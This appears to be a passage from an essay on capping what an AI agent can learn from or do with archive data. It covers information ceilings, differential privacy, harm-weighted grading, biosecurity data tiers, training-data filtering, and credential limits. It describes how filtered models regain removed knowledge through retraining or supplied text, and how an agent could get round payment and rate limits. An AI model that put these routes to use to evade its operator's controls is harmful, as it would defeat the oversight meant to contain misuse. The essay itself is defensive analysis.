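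Stopping at step 2 gives a lower ceiling. Alvim and colleagues prove that the average of T(z) is exactly the largest additive gain across all goals where the payoff of any one action varies by at most 1 between states. For the medical test, the average of T(z) is 0.013, while Pinsker's inequality gives 0.09. If we rescale the clinic's costs so that an untreated case costs 1 instead of 100, the test is worth 0.0064 per person, about half the average of T(z).

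None of this applies to agents with limited computing power, since the formula would allow no gain from the RSA private key. For real programs, the operator has to go back to message length and the factor of 2^k.

### How much a page allows

A page of 3,000 characters takes up 24,000 bits, so it can multiply an agent's chance of reaching its goal by at most 2^24,000, a number with 7,225 digits. If we remove redundancy at the rate Shannon estimated for English, the ceiling still has more than 2,000 digits. Ten characters allow a factor of about 10^24. If the agent had one chance in a billion of reaching its goal unaided, the ceiling would not rule out certain success after the first word or two.

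The ceiling is informative only when the unaided chance is smaller still, as it is for guessing a 128-bit encryption key. If an agent can put 40 yes-or-no questions to a system that holds the key, its chance of naming the key afterwards is at most 2^40/2^128, or about one in 3 × 10^26. The operator can rely on this ceiling without knowing what the questions are or whether the agent chose them cleverly.

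The guessing argument also applies to testing predictive programs. Suppose a company measures the accuracy of such programs on 10,000 hidden test cases. For a program chosen without any knowledge of these cases, the chance that the measured accuracy is off by more than 5 percentage points is at most about 4 in 10^22. Now suppose a developer asks 40 yes-or-no questions about how various programs did on the test, and uses the answers to look for one whose measured accuracy is more than 5 points too high. The answers can raise the developer's chance of finding one by at most a factor of 2^40, to about 4 in 10 billion.

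Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, use this reasoning to let analysts consult the same hidden data many times. They point out that if nearly all the answers are the same, a short description can record them all. Suppose the company answers "fine" or "not fine" up to 1,000 times and stops for good after the fifth "not fine". The answers can then form only about 8 trillion patterns, so a thousand answers count as 43 bits. The developer's chance of success stays below one in a hundred million.

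These ceilings work because someone made the unaided chance of success tiny, by choosing a long key or collecting many test cases. An operator who lets an agent read ordinary documents for ordinary purposes has no such margin. If the unaided chance of repairing a pump is 20%, a fivefold increase is enough to make success certain.

### A budget for what one record can reveal

Differential privacy is a budget that people already use, and its guarantee doesn't depend on anyone's goal. *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) describes its purpose as letting analysts learn about a population while protecting the people whose data they use. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) is a book-length treatment of the theory.

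The definition compares two databases that differ in one person's record. A randomised procedure for answering questions is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every possible answer,

P(answer from one database) ≤ e^ε × P(answer from the other).

When ε is small, the two databases give each answer with almost the same probability, so an answer reveals little about whether the person's record is there or what it contains.

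Suppose an agent asks how many people in a database have a certain disease. The database adds a random error to the true count. Each time the size of the error grows by one person, its probability falls by a factor of e^0.1, or about 1.105. Changing one record changes the true count by at most 1, so it changes the probability of any answer by at most that factor, and the answer satisfies the definition with ε = 0.1. The average size of the error is about ten people.

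With several queries the factors multiply, so the values of ε add. Ten queries at 0.1 each give a total of 1, and changing one person's record can then alter the probability of any set of ten answers by a factor of at most e, or about 2.72. This holds even if the agent chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. Subtracting one permitted total from another revealed the finance director's pay when the answers were exact, but it doesn't get round this limit, because the guarantee covers the answers in combination.

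The guarantee holds for whatever the agent does next. After the ten answers, changing one person's record changes the agent's expected payoff by at most a factor of 2.72, for any non-negative payoff. The operator sets ε in advance, the amounts used by each answer add up, and the ceiling is low, so this budget meets all four requirements for what a single record can contribute.

Keeping the total ε small over many queries quickly reduces accuracy, however. Five hundred queries at 0.1 each would give a total of 50, and a factor of e^50, about 5 × 10^21, protects nobody. To keep the total at 1, the database would have to answer each query at ε = 0.002, with errors of about 500. Errors of that size would hardly be noticeable in counts over a million people but would make counts over a thousand people useless.

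In a variant called local differential privacy, each person's device adds the random errors before sending anything. *Beyond Epsilon* (Gonze, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) lists Google's Chrome browser, Apple's operating systems and Microsoft's Windows 10 among the systems that have adopted it. In this variant, e^ε is the most that any single answer can multiply an attacker's payoff by, whatever the attacker's goal and prior. This limit therefore also covers the rare disclosures that min-capacity averages away.

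Gonze and colleagues warn that two methods with the same ε can leak different amounts of information. Suppose each phone reports a yes-or-no fact truthfully with probability 3/4 and reports the opposite otherwise. A "yes" is then three times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no, so e^ε is 3. Averaged over the possible reports, an attacker's payoff is multiplied by at most 1.5. If the phone instead sends such a report only 4% of the time and a blank otherwise, e^ε is still 3, but the attacker's average payoff is multiplied by at most 1.02.

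A limit on ε and a limit on length restrict different things. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues note that a short answer can violate differential privacy, because a single bit is enough to disclose whether the finance director has the disease. A differentially private answer can also be any length. Both kinds of limit keep max-information small, which they define as the logarithm of the largest factor by which any answer can raise the probability of any particular set of data. An analyst can therefore combine the two kinds of procedure and add up their bounds on max-information.

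### What gets through

Differential privacy can protect a password stored in an archive. Suppose the agent can't open the files and can only ask for statistics about them, with each file treated as one record and a total ε of 1. If a random 50-bit password appears in one file and nowhere else, the agent's chance of naming it afterwards is at most 2.72 in 2^50. But an agent that has to read a manual to repair a pump can't work under this rule, because the rule hides the contents of each file, including the manual.

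The protection also weakens with each copy of the password. If it appears in 40 files, changing it means changing 40 records, and the factor becomes e^40, or about 2 × 10^17. That is more than 2^50, so the guarantee no longer rules anything out.

General facts show up in many records, so differential privacy doesn't hide them either. Alvim and colleagues retell an example by Cynthia Dwork, in which somebody knows that Alan Turing is two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman. A database of Lithuanian women's heights then reveals Turing's height, although he isn't in it. Differential privacy doesn't prevent this and isn't meant to, since the average would be almost the same without any one woman's record.

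General facts of this kind are often what an operator may most want to keep from an agent. Suppose a database records 10,000 chemical experiments, and one catalyst worked in 3,000 of its 5,000 trials while another worked in 2,000 of 5,000. With ε = 0.1 for each query, the agent learns both counts to within about ten, which is enough to know which catalyst to use, even though it can't tell how any particular experiment turned out.

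## Weighting information by the harm it would enable

An operator who is worried about one catalyst can list the harms to prevent, such as someone making a particular chemical, and weight each item of information by how much it would help to cause them. This measure no longer works for every goal, but it uses a loss the operator can estimate instead of the gain of an agent with unknown aims.

### A worth for every set of items

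The operator can set these charges using the "worth assignment" that Alvim and colleagues proposed for records, which gives a worth to every set of items. The worth can represent what an attacker gains by learning the set or the damage its owner suffers. Adding an item never lowers the worth, so no part of a collection is worth more than the whole.

Valuable information could still leak through items that look harmless, so Alvim and colleagues suggest that an item's worth should reflect what can be inferred or computed from it. If a postcode, date of birth and gender together identify a person 60% of the time, that set should be worth at least 60% as much as the person's identity. If someone can compute a private key from a public one, the public key should be worth more than the private key's worth divided by the amount of computation required. For RSA that amount is enormous, so the public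 key's worth can stay close to zero.

Suppose an archive holds an encrypted backup of a company's customer records, the password that decrypts it, and a manager's diary. The company puts the damage from losing the records at 100 units. The same password opens the manager's email, which adds 10 units of damage. Cracking the backup without the password would take an attacker 50 units of computation, on the company's scale for computing. Someone who read the diary would have a 30% chance of guessing the password.

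| Items the agent has | Worth | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | |
| Backup | 2 | 100 divided by the cost of 50 |
| Diary | 3 | 30% of the password's 10 |
| Password | 10 | Opens the email |
| Diary and password | 10 | The diary adds nothing |
| Backup and diary | 33 | 30% of 110 |
| Backup and password | 110 | Opens the records and the email |
| All three | 110 | The diary adds nothing |

The separate worths add up to only 15, because the backup and the password are complements. A running total can still work if the operator counts some items at more than their separate worth. One method is to count each item at the most it could add to any set, which is 100 for the backup, 108 for the password and 31 for the diary. The total is then never less than the items' combined worth, but an agent with an allowance of 50 can read only the diary.

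Every large loss involves the backup, so the operator can do better by assigning 100 to the backup, 10 to the password and 3 to the diary. These values also cover all eight sets, and the agent can now read both the diary and the password. So once the operator has specified the harm, a simple sum can be a valid and useful ceiling. The hard part is filling in the table, or at least finding the item that the large losses depend on.

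A table for n items can need 2^n entries, too many to fill in by hand for a whole archive. Alvim and colleagues reduce the number of judgements by asking the owner to value only the sets that are sensitive in themselves, such as a patient's cancer diagnosis. They calculate the value of sets that matter only for what they reveal, such as smoking habits, starting from what the attacker already knows. The operator therefore again needs information about the receiver.

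The entries also depend on the attacker's attitude to risk. The 33 for the backup and the diary applies to an attacker who will act on a guess. Alvim and colleagues describe another who acts only when certain, and for that attacker the diary would add nothing.

### Grading documents by expected damage

Government classification is a much coarser scheme of this kind. Under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), US officials classify information by how much its unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to harm national security. Information is Confidential if the expected harm is "damage", Secret if it is "serious damage", and Top Secret if it is "exceptionally grave damage". According to The IT Law Wiki, the official must also identify or describe the specific danger.

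These grades aren't added up across documents. Someone with a Secret clearance and a need to see the material can read one Secret document or a thousand. The grade determines who may read each document but doesn't limit how much that person learns overall.

The order also requires officials to choose the lower level when they have significant doubt about which level applies, and to leave information unclassified when they have significant doubt about whether to classify it at all. The preamble's reasons are that democratic principles require citizens to know what their government does and that progress depends on the free flow of information. A ceiling that never underestimated harm would need the higher level when there was doubt.

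Officials may, however, classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal a relationship that meets the standard for classification and that the separate items don't reveal. Suppose no single invoice for fuel, meals or spare parts reveals much about an air base, but anyone with all the invoices can work out how many aircraft are ready to fly. An official could classify the set and leave each invoice unclassified.

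This is one entry in a table of what different combinations of information are worth, and officials can add an entry only for a combination they have noticed. An agent that gathers the invoices from three offices has made a compilation that nobody has graded.

### Tiers for biological data

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar grades for data that could train AI models. It sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels by how much the data could help a model acquire dangerous abilities. Each level keeps most of the controls of the level below and adds stricter ones.

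| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers most of biology | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | Managed, with logs and rate limits |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread between species or escape detection | Accredited users |
| 3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Approval of each use |
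| 4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become worse than the natural forms | Screening beforehand |

Some evidence for the tiers comes from models whose developers left viruses out of the training data. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, the genome model Evo 2 learned from about 9 trillion DNA base pairs, but excluding viruses that infect humans made it worse at predictions about those viruses. Some of the researchers behind the tiers later trained Evo 2 on human-infecting viruses. It got better at predicting viral sequences it hadn't seen and which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity. Experiments like these measure how much capability a particular kind of data adds, so they could eventually replace guesses about how much weight to give that data.

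The tiers assume that a model's abilities stay close to the data it learned from. Bloomfield and colleagues give reason to doubt this: some models predict how well a virus will do from its sequence alone, without the laboratory measurements that the higher levels protect. If a model can generalise from enough Level 1 data, the quantity of data matters as well as the kind. The proposal partly allows for this. From Level 1 upwards, providers would limit how much a user can download in a given time, and the rules could specify data quantities for each tier. Counting is more useful here than in the operator's archive, because each count covers one kind of data and one family of harms.

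Jassi Pannu, one of the researchers behind the proposal, said in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that there was no expert-backed guidance on which data pose meaningful risks. Jaime Yassif, a biosecurity specialist, says it is an open question whether controls on human pathogens would be enough or would have to cover broader biological data.

A weight based only on the harm data could enable also leaves out the harm the same data could prevent. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) considers how the tiers would have worked in early 2020. Studies of how mutations affect the virus's ability to enter human cells might have fallen into Level 3 or 4, yet vaccine developers were using such work to choose candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. The proposal would lift restrictions during outbreaks, but a panel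 would have had to decide whether to do so before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was.

### Removing the material before training

Developers can also remove some documents from a model's training data, which amounts to giving those documents infinite weight. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with language models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

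They used another language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons. Their strong filter removed any document containing at least two of these terms, or 8.42% of documents in the main training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A weaker version passed the flagged documents from the final stage to a small classifier, which cleared nearly half of them. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

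The researchers then asked about facts that are fairly harmless in themselves but accompany dangerous knowledge. Multiple-choice tests can overstate what a model knows. For example, always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-option test. In a stricter version, the models rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and their scores on unrelated subjects didn't noticeably fall.

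Anyone with a copy of a model can try to restore the missing knowledge by training it further. Researchers had undone earlier safeguards within a few hundred training steps, but the filtered models withstood 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't much in absolute terms, since each attack took about 17 hours on two processors. They expect good training text to be harder to get than computing power, because the collection they used and its tests had cost their makers over $200,000.

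The protection from filtering largely disappears when the model can read the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested the models on them with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. An abstract is only a paragraph long, and an agent that searches an archive gets its information the same way. Because a filtered model starts out knowing less, it can gain more from the first relevant document it reads than an unfiltered model would.

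Circuit breaking, which trains a model so that harmful topics scramble its internal processing, made the models much worse at using the abstracts. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could use this weakness by keeping the removed material in a separate database and letting the model consult it only when working for trusted users. The provider would then need to guard a small, clearly marked collection rather than grade a whole archive. This helps only if the material is hard to find elsewhere. If a search tool can find it, a person could too, so O'Brien and colleagues expect the model to add little.

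These results are good evidence that filtering makes knowledge harder to restore, but they don't show the most an attacker could get out of a filtered model. They come from fairly small models and tests of factual knowledge, and an untried attack might work better.

### What a list of harms leaves out

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists ways that true information can cause harm or help someone cause it. Some of these hazards suit a grading system. For example, a grader can find and mark a file that contains what Bostrom calls a data hazard, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a nuclear weapon.

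An idea hazard can enable harm without a detailed file. The bare suggestion that a fission reaction could power a bomb may be all the guidance a capable group of physicists needs. A filter based on technical terms could easily miss a sentence like that, and a tier defined by types of laboratory data wouldn't cover it.

Bostrom also describes attention hazards, in which somebody points to a fact that was already public and so saves others from having to look for it. A published table of weights could do this, since the highest weights would show an attacker where to start. As a precaution, O'Brien and colleagues did not release the documents their filters had removed. Under a related rule in the US classification order, officials can reclassify information after its release only if, among other conditions, they can recover it without drawing undue attention to it.

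Other hazards on Bostrom's list have nothing to do with weapons. If customers can learn their risk of illness from genetic tests but their insurers can't, those at low risk may stop buying insurance, and the market can fail. Human genetic data would be at Level 0 in the biological tiers, which grade only pathogen data. That is reasonable for preventing pandemics, but a low total under one list of harms doesn't show that the risk of any other harm is low.

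Even for a listed harm, the graders may not foresee how people will combine data, models and other components. *From capability uplift to capability governance* recommends assessing the abilities that emerge from these combinations instead of judging each part alone. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* summarises a RAND research report that applies this to suspicious behaviour. Someone might question several models, approach several DNA manufacturers and buy materials from separate sellers. Each contact looks ambiguous alone, and the pattern appears only when someone combines the records. If each company kept its own information budget, each might record only a small total.

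Some hazards become visible only after the information is public, as the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD's code did. The proposed data tiers would apply only to new data, because nobody can withdraw what is already on the web. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026) recommends that governments regularly reassess the restrictions. Reassessment can correct the weight given to the data for future readers, but it doesn't affect anyone who already has the data.

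### Limiting what information acts through

The operator can also limit how an agent uses what it knows. Suppose the agent finds the password to a company's payment account. The account can pay only approved suppliers, at most ten times a day and up to £200 each time, and the password expires after a week. If the bank enforces these rules, the agent can't move more than £14,000 with that password, regardless of what else it has read or how capable it is.

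This ceiling works like the one on petrol, because each payment uses up part of the allowance. The operator doesn't need to know the agent's prior, its hidden abilities or which documents complement each other. But the limits depend on one another. Without the daily limit, the agent could split a large payment into hundreds of small ones, and without the expiry date, it could take £2,000 a day until somebody noticed.

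The ceiling is in pounds, so it doesn't prevent harms that take little money to cause, such as a £50 order for something dangerous. The permission to pay only approved suppliers also fails if a supplier is an accomplice, if the bank's software has an exploitable flaw, or if the agent can get another program with wider permissions to make the payment.

A limit on attempts protects a secret the agent doesn't know, such as a random password, but an agent that has read the secret needs only one attempt. Such limits also often apply to each account separately, so an agent that guesses three times at the four-digit PIN for each of 10,000 cards will get into three of them on average. The limit also works only where somebody else counts the attempts. Once the agent has copied an encrypted backup to its own computer, it can test passwords there for as long as it likes.

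An expiry date limits how long the agent can use a credential, such as a password or access key. If a key lasts an hour and the database releases 100 records a minute, the agent can take at most 6,000 records. Without that rate limit, an hour may be long enough to copy everything, and the agent keeps the copies after the key expires. Expiry also provides no protection if the agent has permission to issue itself a new key.

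*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) recommends unrestricted downloads only for the tools with the lowest risk, mainly because a downloaded model can be copied. A user who has the complete model can remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the developer can't get it back. For riskier tools, the paper recommends that developers run the tool on their own computers and let users send it requests. The developer can then monitor use and keep the safeguards in place, so the checks on each user can be less strict than for a download.

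*Know your scientist* argues that content restrictions are inadequate for biology and proposes also checking the people who make requests. Research institutions would vouch for their members, and tool hosts would screen outputs and monitor each user's behaviour over time for worrying patterns. These checks can catch misuse that no single request reveals, but they cover only requests that go through the host.

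These limits don't stop an agent from telling others what it has learned. If it shares the password to the payment account, the £14,000 ceiling still holds, because the ceiling applies to anyone who uses the account. But if it shares the name of a catalyst, the recipient can use that catalyst in a laboratory the operator doesn't control.

In a trusted research environment, which Bloomfield and colleagues recommend for the most sensitive biological data, researchers send their programs to the data and take away only results that have passed the operator's check. A model trained there on the most hazardous data would have to stay inside. The check works best on large outputs such as whole data sets. A four-digit PIN fits into 14 bits and the name of a catalyst into a few words, so a reviewer would have to recognise the one dangerous phrase in an otherwise ordinary report.

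If the phrase gets out, only limits on materials and equipment remain. According to Homeland Security News Wire's summary of RAND's report, these might stop individuals with few resources. States and other well-resourced groups may be able to get around them, so the report recommends deterring those groups by raising the expected cost of an attack.
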